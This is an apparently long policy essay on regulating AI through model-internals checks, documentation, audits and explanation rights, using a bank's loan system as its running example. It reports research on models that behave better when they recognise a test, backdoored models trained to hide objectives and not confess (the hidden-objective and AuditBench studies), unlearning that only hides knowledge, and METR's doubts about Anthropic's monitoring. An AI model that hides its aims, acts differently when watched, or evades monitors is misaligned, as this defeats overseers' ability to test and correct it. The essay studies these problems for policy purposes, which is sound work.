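The UK institute thinks no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning, so it makes sense to examine a model's internals as well as its written reasoning. A model that leaves a hint out of its written reasoning may still represent it in its activations, where a probe or lens might find it.

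### The case for requirements on internals

The main argument for examining a model's internals is that a model can behave well in every test and still be unsafe. In 2025, for example, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, according to Nanda, Engels and colleagues, but it had become better at recognising tests and took the most ethical action when it did. When Lindsey's team subtracted the pattern of activations associated with recognising a test, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

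An honest technical file would have recorded the original result of 0%, and an auditor who reran the tests would have got the same figure. The 8% also needs caution, because subtracting a pattern can disturb a model in other ways. Nanda raises a similar doubt about later experiments of this kind, where changing how readily a model writes words about testing may itself change what it does next. Even so, a safety regulator would want to know that the first figure depended on the model recognising the test.

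As a second example, developers sometimes train a model to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, and then show that it fails questions on the subject. Most of the methods Shone and Dunlap tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A developer who relied on the model's wrong answers could sincerely document that it was safe to release, even though somebody might later recover the knowledge.

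In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that observing a model's behaviour cannot rule out that it is deceptive or seeks power, and he compared the tool needed to an MRI scan. The essay also mentions mortgages, where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions, so they cannot use some opaque models. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

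Amodei made two modest requests of governments. They should require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release, and they should use export controls on chips to slow China down and gain time for the research. He explicitly opposed making these tests compulsory at that stage, because it wasn't clear what a law should require companies to do. Anthropic has one of the largest interpretability teams, so a disclosure rule would also make it look good, but the size of its team makes its reluctance to ask for more fairly persuasive.

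### The case that nobody could comply

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that anyone will ever fully explain the inside of a large model. They compare large models to other complex systems, such as weather and brains, which people can't understand by tracking every small part. A model may take up a terabyte of storage. An explanation short enough for a person to grasp would have to leave out nearly all of that, and there may be no accurate short version. They also argue that years of work by talented researchers have produced little of practical value.

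Hendrycks and Hiscott were writing about where to direct research, but their argument applies more strongly to law. Unlike a research team, which can abandon an approach that fails, a provider under a legal duty has to submit something. It would probably submit an impressive graph of a few selected prompts, and the regulator would have no agreed standard for rejecting it. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the field's risks, and a certificate based on such a graph would increase that risk.

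A mandate could also write the wrong method into law. In early 2024, sparse autoencoders were the obvious choice. A statute that named them would have taken effect at about the time DeepMind's researchers concluded that their work on them was misdirected. Since then, the Jacobian lens, natural language autoencoders and renewed interest in single neurons have all appeared within a six-month period.

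Supporters of a demanding law could reply that it would bring more money and people into the research. Such laws have worked for some technologies, such as cleaner car engines, where engineers could measure emissions and see how far they were from the limit. Nobody has a comparable measure of how much of a language model they understand. A research subsidy would bring in the same money without requiring providers to claim they had solved a problem that remains unsolved.

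The criticism has also become less accurate since 2025 as a judgement of practical value. Hendrycks and Hiscott preferred to work from the top down, studying how a model represents whole concepts, which is roughly what probes, the Jacobian lens and activation descriptions do. Their argument is a strong objection to a duty to explain the whole mechanism, but it is compatible with a duty to use these partial tools and be honest about their failures.

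### Narrower duties

The simplest such duty would require the provider of a powerful model to report which checks of the model's internals it ran before release, on which version, and with what results. This is close to Amodei's request. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish some of this information voluntarily, so the duty would add little work for them. The law would mainly stop a company from leaving out a check whose result was embarrassing. A company that had run no such checks would have to say so, which would also be useful for a regulator to know.

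The report should include error rates for both missed problems and false alarms. Suppose a provider uses a deception probe that catches 95% of deceptive responses and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If a million responses a day include 100 deceptive ones, the probe will catch 95 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred will be real. It would be true to call the probe "95% effective", but nobody could act on that description without also knowing the false alarm rate and roughly how common deception is. The probe might still work very well for choosing which responses to send to a second, slower check.

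Error rates are hard to measure for the problems that matter most. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can't check directly whether a model represents a conversation as a test, so they compare more and less realistic conversations and see whether their tool's readings change as expected. They also have an automated investigator look for the cause of bad behaviour in a model that other researchers trained to misbehave. The tool improved the investigator's results, but a planted fault may be easier to find than one that developed by itself. Providers should therefore have to describe the cases behind each error rate, and a regulator should prefer cases that an outsider designed and kept secret.

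Requiring a comparison with a simple method that uses only the model's text would also be useful. If counting words works nearly as well as an internal monitor, the monitor adds little assurance.

A model's written reasoning needs its own reporting requirement. Providers could report how well each new model solves hard problems without written reasoning, and whether training rewarded or penalised the content of that reasoning. OpenAI has published monitorability findings for GPT-6 Astra, which shows that reporting performance without written reasoning is feasible. Reporting the training incentives would warn regulators when a model's reasoning might look harmless because of how it was trained. Regulators should penalise providers for failing to report, but not for reporting bad results, because penalising bad results would discourage testing.

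Some details shouldn't be public, because a person who knew exactly what a monitor detects could try to train or prompt a model to evade the monitor. The full figures might go to the regulator and a summary to everyone else. To verify the figures, the regulator would need white-box access or auditors who have it.

These duties would fall on the company that develops the language model. A bank that rents the model over the internet usually can't see its activations, so it couldn't run the checks. The checks would also be of little use to the refused applicant, because an error rate for a deception probe doesn't explain a refusal. If the applicant suspects that the model reacted to a foreign name, the bank can test this without access to the model's internals by changing only the name and rerunning the file many times.

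## What can documentation and audits establish?

Good records and an independent audit can show how accurate a system is, which groups it treats worse, and whether its developer tested it properly. They rarely explain why a bank refused a particular applicant, and auditors haven't yet been able to rule out hidden faults in the most capable language models. Auditors' findings depend heavily on what the company lets them see, and many companies publish much less than lawmakers and researchers hoped.

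### The main documents

*Datasheets for Datasets*, first circulated in 2018 by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, borrowed an idea from electronics, where components come with a sheet stating their operating limits. A datasheet records why the data behind a model was collected, what it contains and leaves out, how it was cleaned and labelled, and which uses are unsuitable. Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, cover the trained model. A card describes the model's intended uses and its training and test data, and reports accuracy separately for groups and combinations of groups, such as women over 60. Without that breakdown, an overall accuracy of 90% could hide an accuracy of 70% for a small group.

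System cards describe a whole product, including the safeguards around the model. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in 2023, and leading developers now usually release one with each new language model, reporting how the model did in tests for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. A risk report argues for a conclusion, for example that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and sets out the evidence.

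Decision logs record individual cases. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) describe a very thorough log that covers each case's source data, the model's inference and recommendation, the decision, the resulting action and its effects. It also includes an entry whenever one AI agent hands work to another. A bank with a single scoring model could use a much simpler log.

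### A complete file for the loan system

The AI Act's technical file would include much of the following, though the Act doesn't use these names for the documents.

| Document | What it would contain | A question it could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Which past loans the developer used, from which years and lenders, and who is missing | Did the developer train the system on borrowers like this bank's? |
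| Model card | Intended uses, accuracy overall and for each group, known weak spots | For which applicants is the score less reliable? |
| System card | The pass mark, the loan officer's role, any software that reads documents | What happens between the score and the refusal? |
| Change log | Each version of the model, with test results and the reason for the change | Which version scored this applicant? |
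| Decision log | The data, score, officer's decision and stated reason for each application | Did the bank use the right facts, and do officers ever overrule the score? |
| Risk report | The main ways the system could do harm, the safeguards and the remaining doubts | Why did the bank think the system was fit to use? |

An auditor could use this file to check whether low scores predict default, a check that Germany's Federal Court of Justice has ruled an applicant cannot demand under the GDPR. The auditor would group past borrowers by score and compare predicted defaults with actual ones. Here is an invented example with a pass mark of 200.

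| Score | Predicted to default | Men who defaulted | Women who defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200–219 | 10% | 10% | 6% |
| 220–239 | 6% | 6% | 4% |
| 240 or more | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Women who barely passed defaulted less often than men with the same scores, so the system probably scores many women too low. It presumably refused some women who were better risks than some of the men it accepted. Even a truthful refusal letter could not reveal this. The auditor also needs enough cases. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women in the top row, a gap of four percentage points would be very unlikely to arise by chance, but with 100 of each it easily could.

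Even a complete file can't show whether the people a bank refused would have repaid, because the bank never finds out. The developer has to guess, and should explain how in the datasheet. Outside mortgage lending, US lenders generally may not ask applicants for their sex or race, so auditors of other loans often have to estimate both from names and addresses.

### What auditors can find with different access

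An auditor who sees only documents can notice missing tests, contradictions and conclusions that don't follow from the evidence, but has to take the figures on trust. If the developer tested the system on unusually easy cases, the error rates in the model card will be correct for those cases but too low for ordinary use.

With black-box access, the auditor can run new cases through the system. For the loan model this is very useful. The auditor can change only an applicant's name, or submit thousands of invented applications to see who fails. Random testing is much less useful against rare faults. Suppose a fault occurs in a fraction p of cases, and the auditor tests n random cases without finding it. The highest p that is still reasonably compatible with this result, at the usual 95% confidence level, satisfies:

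(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 clean tests, the auditor can conclude that the fault probably occurs in fewer than one case in 1,000. A language model that handles a million conversations a day could still show the fault in up to 1,000 of them. This estimate holds only if the test cases resemble real use and the model doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test.

Stephen Casper and colleagues argue for more access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). With white-box access, an auditor can use the model's weights to calculate which small changes to an input are most likely to cause a failure, instead of guessing. The auditor can also inspect the model's internal activity, or train it a little further to see whether abilities the developer claimed to have removed come back. An auditor who can only query the model will find it hard to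 work out why a failure happened, and therefore whether a proposed fix would address the cause or only the examples found in the audit.

Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to training data, code, documentation and internal test results. For a loan system, this may matter more than access to the weights. An auditor might find from the training data that the developer labelled everybody who repaid late as a defaulter, and employees may remember a test that nobody wrote up.

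Companies object that auditors could leak valuable model weights. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can work through a remote interface that doesn't let them copy the model, or in a secure room on the company's premises, with legal penalties for leaks. Banks and their examiners already handle confidential records in similar ways, so the risk of leaks seems a better reason to control auditors' access than to refuse it.

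### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much access matters. They trained a language model on documents describing invented quirks of reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. One supposed quirk was giving higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate, even when it was unsuitable. The model learned to give answers that reward models would score highly according to the documents, and further training taught it not to disclose this.

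Four teams who didn't know the objective then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only query the model as a customer would, failed.

This result supports the argument for more access, but the experiment involved only one model and four teams. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the result doesn't show which they needed. Searching the training data for odd documents is much simpler than analysing a network, but auditors of a real model might not have documents that describe the fault so plainly.

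Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *AuditBench*. They built 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, and trained them not to confess. The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation.

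| Tools, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with a second model writing many varied openings | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Writing the first words of the model's answer for it, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Altering the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

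The three best tools didn't involve looking inside the model. Without the second model, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat. Tools that inspected or altered activations raised the success rate on the easiest models from 40.2% to an average of 46.9%, but sparse autoencoders added little on any type of model. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce accurate clues without helping the agent, which sometimes used the tool too little, couldn't pick out the useful clues, or failed to turn them into a hypothesis.

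This contradicts Casper and colleagues less than it seems to. The best techniques require controls that an ordinary chat window doesn't provide, so a legal right to "query the system" might not include them. The agent also lacked the models' original training data, which the successful teams had in 2025. And the advantage of the best tools largely disappeared on the hardest models, which had learned from examples of the bad behaviour and had stronger training against confessing. A more capable auditor might do better, though a more capable model might also hide more. For now, I would have an audit law prioritise access to training data and unrestricted querying over access to weights, and require all three for the most powerful models.

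### What companies disclose in practice

New York City has required audits of some hiring software since 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates or employees must have had an independent auditor test it for bias within the past year. It must also publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

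impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most often selected group

If the tool selects 40% of men and 28% of women, the ratio for women is 0.70. US regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool, though ordinary discrimination law still applies. The ratio also doesn't adjust for qualifications, so it can't show by itself that the tool is unfair.

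For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may still have complied with the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool qualifies. An outsider can't distinguish an employer with no such tool from one that has a badly biased tool and has decided that the law doesn't apply.

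Enforcement has been weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city department responsible had received only two complaints in about two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The low number of complaints is unsurprising, since a rejected candidate who received no notice would be unlikely to know that an audit was missing.

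The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores developers of large general-purpose models on 100 disclosure criteria. The average score was about 41 in the December 2025 edition, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the fall came from stricter criteria and a different group of companies, but Meta's and Mistral's own scores also dropped sharply. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed especially little about their training data and about the effects of their models after release.

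IBM's score shows that near-complete disclosure is commercially possible, at least for a company that sells mostly to other businesses. The index doesn't measure whether the disclosures are true or the models are safe, so a developer could score well by describing a dangerous model precisely.

### Model-risk rules for banks

Banking regulators have worked on this problem for longer. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another US regulator, the OCC, issued guidance on the risk that a bank loses money by relying on a faulty model. It asked banks to keep an inventory of their models and to document each one well enough for somebody unfamiliar with it to understand how it works. It also called for "effective challenge", meaning that competent people who didn't build the model criticise it and have enough influence to get it changed. They check whether the method makes sense, monitor the model in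 use, and compare its predictions with what happened. The bank also has to do this for models it buys.

US regulators replaced this guidance in April 2026 with a more flexible version. The new version keeps the main ideas but is aimed mostly at banks with over $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents. It therefore covers a large bank's credit scorecard but may not cover a language model that reads loan files, even though the model's errors could affect the same decisions.

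By contrast, Canada's Guideline E-23, from the federal banking and insurance supervisor, expressly includes AI. It takes effect in May 2027 and mainly calls for governance, testing and records, with more of each for riskier models. In July, *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* (Friesen, 2026) said banks and insurers had less than a year to prove how their AI makes decisions. That description makes the guideline sound more like a duty to explain model internals than it is.

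These rules have a considerable advantage over Local Law 144 because a supervisor can examine the bank's records and press the bank to fix any problems. But their main purpose is to protect the bank. A model that wrongly refuses a few thousand reliable borrowers costs the bank some profit but may never threaten its finances. The rejected applicants also have no right to see the records.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

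Anthropic has given an outside auditor unusually good access to its evidence about its language models. Its 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that misaligned models, meaning ones that act against their developers' intentions, were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm.

One claim in the argument is that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training deliberately designed to go wrong, details of how it trained the current models, and the results of its alignment tests. If such misalignment did exist, the company considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The argument therefore depends heavily on the tests and on the company's account of training. The report's stated limitations include the possibility that models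 recognise tests more often than the company believes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, had raised a similar concern in its March review of an earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026).

In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, their assessment of the August argument. They worked from the internal version, which contained examples that the public version left out. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training.

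The withheld examples made the reviewers think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.

It is reasonable to accept a conclusion while rejecting the evidence for it, as a hypothetical calculation shows. Suppose the chance that a model is badly misaligned is 10% before testing, and an aligned model always passes the tests. If a misaligned model would also pass 90% of the time, a pass only reduces the 10% to about 9%. If a misaligned model would pass only 10% of the time, a pass reduces it to about 1%. The company's technical file would contain the same clean result either way. To judge how strongly that result supports the conclusion, a reader needs to know how often a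 misaligned model would pass, and METR doubted that Anthropic could establish this.

METR's reason for agreeing also won't hold indefinitely. If a model is safe because it can't do much harm, that doesn't show that a more capable successor will be safe.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. It relied only on the internal report, whereas for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the auditors also saw other internal materials, received written answers and interviewed employees. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the October review but made no redactions, and METR changed only minor points in response to Anthropic's comments.

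The terms were already changing by then. A Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, describes how Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, and had no veto over what they published. Anthropic could still redact confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the auditors had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The auditors learned more with better access, but could publish a smaller share of it.

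The same investigation showed how much a report's wording can matter. In its public report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version was less definite, giving a central estimate just below two and admitting that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says the models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

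### The case for audits over individual explanations

Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) that a right to an explanation is probably not the remedy people need. Most people lack the time, money and expertise to use such a right, and many harms fall on groups, so no single member can see them. Edwards and Veale called the belief that individual rights would solve the problem a "transparency fallacy". They placed more hope in other parts of the GDPR, such as impact assessments, certification and duties to design systems well from the beginning, which apply even if nobody complains.

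Later evidence mostly supports them. For example, the Uber drivers waited a long time for a fine, and many participants in the UK credit experiment missed that an algorithm had ignored relevant facts. One auditor with the loan file could find the unfair scores in the invented table above, even if none of the refused women suspected anything.

Joshua Kroll and colleagues, in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), argued that publishing a system's source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. Few people can read the code, and having it doesn't prove that the company ran that code on a particular case. They proposed building the means of checking into the system. For a bank, it could work like this:

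1. Before using a scoring rule, the bank publishes a cryptographic commitment, a short code calculated from the rule. The code reveals nothing about the rule, but the bank can't later substitute another rule without the code failing to match.
2. The bank scores an applicant and commits to the data it used in the same way.
3. It gives her a zero-knowledge proof, which lets her computer confirm that the committed rule produces this score from her data, without disclosing the rule.
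4. A regulator who has the actual rule checks separately that it is lawful.

This would have helped CK, the Austrian phone customer, who had no way of testing whether the credit agency's explanation was true. She could have confirmed that the agency had applied the rule it had committed to, while the agency kept its formula secret. She still wouldn't have known whether the rule was sensible, and the proof wouldn't have detected errors in the data about her, so the result could still have been wrong. Such proofs also take a lot of computation for large models. But a bank could use commitments without the proofs to stop anybody from rewriting its decision log after a complaint.

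### Paperwork, control and remedies

One objection is that documentation becomes a formality. A company can fill in every heading of a model card with vague sentences, and New York employers can commission an audit, publish an alarming number and change nothing. Requiring longer documents may also make it easier to hide important information.

Company documentation can include unflattering disclosures, as Anthropic's report does. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, picks out some that no company would include just to make itself look good. Among other things, Anthropic disclosed that it had exposed models' written reasoning to grading pressure during training, trained directly on misaligned behaviour in a production run, and left unrestricted agents unmonitored while they had access to sensitive resources. Outside review can also lead to changes. When METR (2026)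 reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report, it found that the section didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR then updated its review, expecting Anthropic to revise the public text.

These examples come from a company that chose to disclose more than it had to, so they don't show that a legal duty would produce the same candour. Companies would find it harder to satisfy a duty with empty text if it required results on specified tests that somebody else could rerun. For example, an auditor with the decision log can recalculate a table of default rates by score and sex, but the statement "We assessed the system for bias" is almost impossible to check.

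A more serious problem is that the developer decides which tests to run, what to record and whom to let in. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR discloses that its staff have social ties to employees of AI companies and share a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has granted. Embedded evaluators also lack the legal powers of the supervisors who work inside banks, to whom Anthropic's chief executive had compared them.

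METR's criticisms of Anthropic are some evidence that its judgement is independent, but they don't show that it has authority, because nothing obliged the company to act on them. A law could fix this by letting the regulator choose the auditor, funding audits through a levy on the industry, and requiring companies to give auditors access. The same auditor could ask several companies the same questions, which would make evasive answers easier to spot. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot of this kind, covering the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

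Cotra (2026), who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, thinks in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" safety claims is premature, because companies' claims are too general to prove or disprove. Auditors should instead produce new evidence and publish as much as they can. Outside scientists would still have to trust that the auditors weren't lying, but they could judge for themselves what the evidence means and recognise an auditor that was too friendly. This is a good standard but a hard one to meet, as the November assessment shows, since most of its best evidence was redacted. When evidence has to stay secret, auditors should at least have the right, as METR did, to disclose that the company removed something and whether their conclusions depended on it.

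The remaining objection is that an audit does nothing for the individual applicant. If an auditor reports that the bank scores women too low, the bank may correct the model for future applicants but let past refusals stand. Lawmakers can deal with this by requiring the bank to use its decision log to identify and reassess the people affected, since few of them would otherwise learn that they had a claim.

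Reassessing applicants after an audit won't help someone whose problem is specific to her own file. Suppose a bank decides 100,000 applications and wrongly refuses 1% of them because of scattered data errors, such as a debt counted twice. An auditor who samples 300 files will find about three of these errors and could fairly describe the system as 99% free of them. The other 1,000 or so applicants will stay refused unless they see the figures the bank used and notice the mistake.

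## Can a duty at one level be met without the others?

A duty at one level can sometimes be met without the others. A bank that applies a fixed rule can explain a refusal without studying a model, and a regulator can check a powerful model for dangerous aims without explaining any decision. But a bank that buys its scores usually can't explain them accurately unless its suppliers keep good records and share them. The applicant's explanation therefore depends heavily on documentation. It depends much less on model internals, because a company can often find out what caused a refusal without knowing how the model works inside.

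### One request, traced backwards

Suppose a bank refuses a loan and gives "existing debt" as the main reason. The applicant owes only €4,000, so she asks for an explanation. The bank bought the score from a software company, whose system uses a third company's language model to read bank statements. The language model has mistaken her €12,000 credit limit for a debt. To discover this, the companies would have to work backwards:

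1. The bank looks up its log of the decision, which should contain the score, the pass mark, the officer's reason and the version of the system.
2. It uses the software company's instructions to work out what the score means and which inputs could have lowered it.
3. The software company finds the figures that the system used, and reruns the same version with altered figures to see what would have changed the result.
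4. It compares any doubtful figure with the bank statement and with the language model's output.

The error emerges in the last step, or earlier if somebody shows the applicant the €12,000 figure. The bank can correct the refusal before anyone knows why the language model confused a limit with a debt, though the model's developer might want to find out to stop it happening again. Even in step 3, the software company only needs to know how its model behaves on cases close to the applicant's, which it can learn by running the model.

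### Where the chain breaks

The log may be incomplete. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Jankov and Piernot, 2026) explains that companies often record an AI service's inputs and outputs but leave out the model version, the prompt, the thresholds and any later processing. Such a log would contain the applicant's bank statement and her score, but not the €12,000 that arose in between.

The model may also have changed. The software company can archive its own scoring model and rerun it years later, but it can't archive a language model that another company hosts. If the developer has since replaced that model, the new version might read the statement correctly. The software company would then see a debt of €4,000 and could wrongly conclude that no error had occurred. Saving each intermediate figure at the time of the decision would prevent this.

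A company that reaches a model only through an online service also knows little about how its developer built it. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, studied this problem with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. The AI Act entitles a company that builds on a general-purpose model to only some of the information authorities can see, and not to details such as the reasons for the main design choices. The company must still show that the finished recruitment or credit system complies with the law. If the model is openly available, the company can fill some of the gap by applying explanation tools to the model's internal representations. With a closed model, it mostly has to experiment from outside, for example by deleting parts of a CV to see how the score changes.

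The Act expects the companies to agree in writing on what information and access they need. But a small software company has little bargaining power against a leading AI developer, and Punzi and colleagues report that the AI Office hasn't yet published the voluntary model contract terms the Act envisages.

Asking companies to volunteer the information doesn't work well either. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, scored 39 fact sheets that companies had completed about AI systems they sold to US local governments. Sixteen got full marks for describing what the system was for and where it shouldn't be used. But 22 disclosed little or nothing relevant about the training data, and 21 gave no performance results. Some companies were reluctant to share details because competitors might get the sheets through public records requests. Others had built on models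 such as GPT-4 and said they had no access to the information. A legal duty could overcome the reluctance, but a company can't disclose what its supplier hasn't told it.

Combining several models creates a further problem. If the software company can't afford to query the language model repeatedly, it may have to build its explanation out of explanations from its supplier. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, studied explanations like LIME's, which estimate how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. For two models in a row and a single input, the calculation is:

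effect of input on final score = effect of input on first output × effect of first output on final score

Errors in the estimates multiply too. If every estimate is 10% too high, the result is 21% too high with two models and 61% too high with five. The paper proves more generally that the upper limit on the expected squared error can grow exponentially with the length of the chain. The actual error may be much smaller, especially if each model responds only weakly to its inputs.

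The researchers also simulated chains of small neural networks on artificial data. As the chains got longer, the combined explanations differed more from explanations produced by testing the whole system at once. People who followed a combined explanation would consistently have had to change more about themselves to reverse the decision than people who followed a whole-system one. The simulation is too artificial to show how large the effect would be for a real lender, but it shows that each company can supply a reasonable explanation while the applicant gets bad advice.

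Testing the whole system at once avoids this. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues assume that companies will rarely do so, because an explanation can take hundreds or thousands of queries and each one adds to the fees. That is a good reason not to expect such testing for every decision. But if assessing an application costs €0.02, a thousand reruns cost €20, which a bank could afford when someone disputes a refusal.

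It is also unclear which model a company should explain. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, ask whether it should combine the explanations of all the models or explain only the last one, and find few or no standards for this. In the loan example, an explanation of the last model alone would be accurate, because a debt of €12,000 really did lower the score, but it would hide the mistake.

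### The bank owes an answer that its supplier has

The legal scholar Simona Demková argued in MediaLaws in 2024 that the right to an explanation is the weakest link in the AI Act's chain of responsibility, because Article 86 binds only the deployer. Her example is ETIAS, the EU's system for authorising travel by visitors who don't need a visa. An officer could tell a refused traveller that a search had produced a match and that somebody had checked it manually. This would probably satisfy the Act, but it wouldn't help the traveller prepare an appeal. The officer also wouldn't know whether the match came from discriminatory profiling.

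Demková proposes reading the article as requiring officers to consult the system's provider, in this case the EU border agency Frontex. Public authorities' existing duty under EU law to give reasons for their decisions supports this proposal. Private banks have no equivalent duty under the EU Charter, but the CJEU's judgment in CK's case still gives them a reason to consult their suppliers, since they can't describe the procedure "actually applied" if they don't know it. However, Article 13 mainly deals with instructions that the provider writes in advance, and neither it nor Article 86 clearly obliges a supplier to answer questions about an individual applicant. Günther and colleagues suggest that providers could supply explanation cards under Article 13. These would cover part of the gap.

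*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) objects more generally that no company in the chain knows how the whole system works, so placing every duty on one of them makes it liable for things outside its knowledge and control. This is a fair complaint about a law that binds only the bank, but it doesn't justify sending the applicant to three different companies. A shop that sells a faulty kettle has to deal with the customer and can then claim against the manufacturer. A bank could likewise answer to the applicant if the law entitled it to the necessary information from its suppliers.

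### When one level is enough

Suppose a bank refuses every applicant with an income below €15,000. It can fully explain a refusal by stating the rule and the income it recorded. Debevoise point out that a reviewer with enough time can trace how a program of this kind reached any result. There is no opaque model to analyse, and the applicant doesn't need a technical file to spot an error in her recorded income. Somebody may still need to check whether the rule is lawful, but that is a separate question from why the bank refused her.

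A provider or regulator checking whether a very capable model has dangerous aims needs to examine the model's internals, its training and its behaviour in tests. A duty to explain decisions to end users would add nothing here, because the check doesn't decide anyone's application. The check still depends on documentation, because an outsider can't judge it without a record of how the provider ran it and how often it fails.

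Debevoise would extend the same freedom to many decisions that use language models, because we don't expect people to explain their own thinking completely. A loan officer can't list every factor that influenced her or say exactly how much each one counted. She may not know whether her gloomy view of the economy changed her decision. If an AI tool could identify the two most important factors but not their exact weights, Debevoise thinks we would know about as much as we do when a person decides.

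This seems a reasonable standard for a refusal letter, but the tool has to identify the right two factors. Debevoise also warns that a language model asked for its reasons will almost certainly give an inaccurate answer. Someone therefore has to test the stated reasons by changing the inputs, and keep a record of the results. The bank needs that record, but not an account of the model's mechanism.

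### Could good test results replace explanations?

Alex John London's argument for valuing verification over explanation can extend beyond medicine. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) defends a more general view, computational reliabilism, which holds that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning it tends to produce true outputs. The evidence for reliability can come from technical performance, from the scientific methods behind the algorithm, and from scrutiny by people who know the field. None of this evidence requires tracing how the algorithm reached a particular output.

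Durán doesn't think high accuracy is enough to make a system reliable. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to classify the people in about 1,850 ID photographs as criminals or non-criminals. Its AUROC was 0.954. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, it did no better than chance, so it seemed to have found a real pattern in the original photographs. But there is no scientific basis for inferring criminality from a face, so Durán considers the network unreliable. Knowing which facial features it used wouldn't justify the inference. Durán acknowledges the possible reply that such an explanation could expose the problem by showing that the network relied on nothing scientifically relevant.

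This is a good argument against requiring an explanation of a system's mechanism before anyone may use it, but a poor one against requiring documentation, because outsiders need the records to judge how scientists built and tested an algorithm. It also doesn't settle the applicant's complaint, because even a reliable system may have refused her by mistake.

### A separate explanation for each audience

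On the layered view, the law should require a separate explanation for each audience. A loan applicant would get the figures and the reasons, the loan officer the system's known weaknesses, and the auditor the technical file. Those responsible for a powerful model's safety would also get the results of checks on its internals.

Górski shows why one explanation can't easily serve everyone. A model might give income half the weight on average across all applicants, while credit history decides one applicant's case. The average would help an auditor but mislead that applicant.

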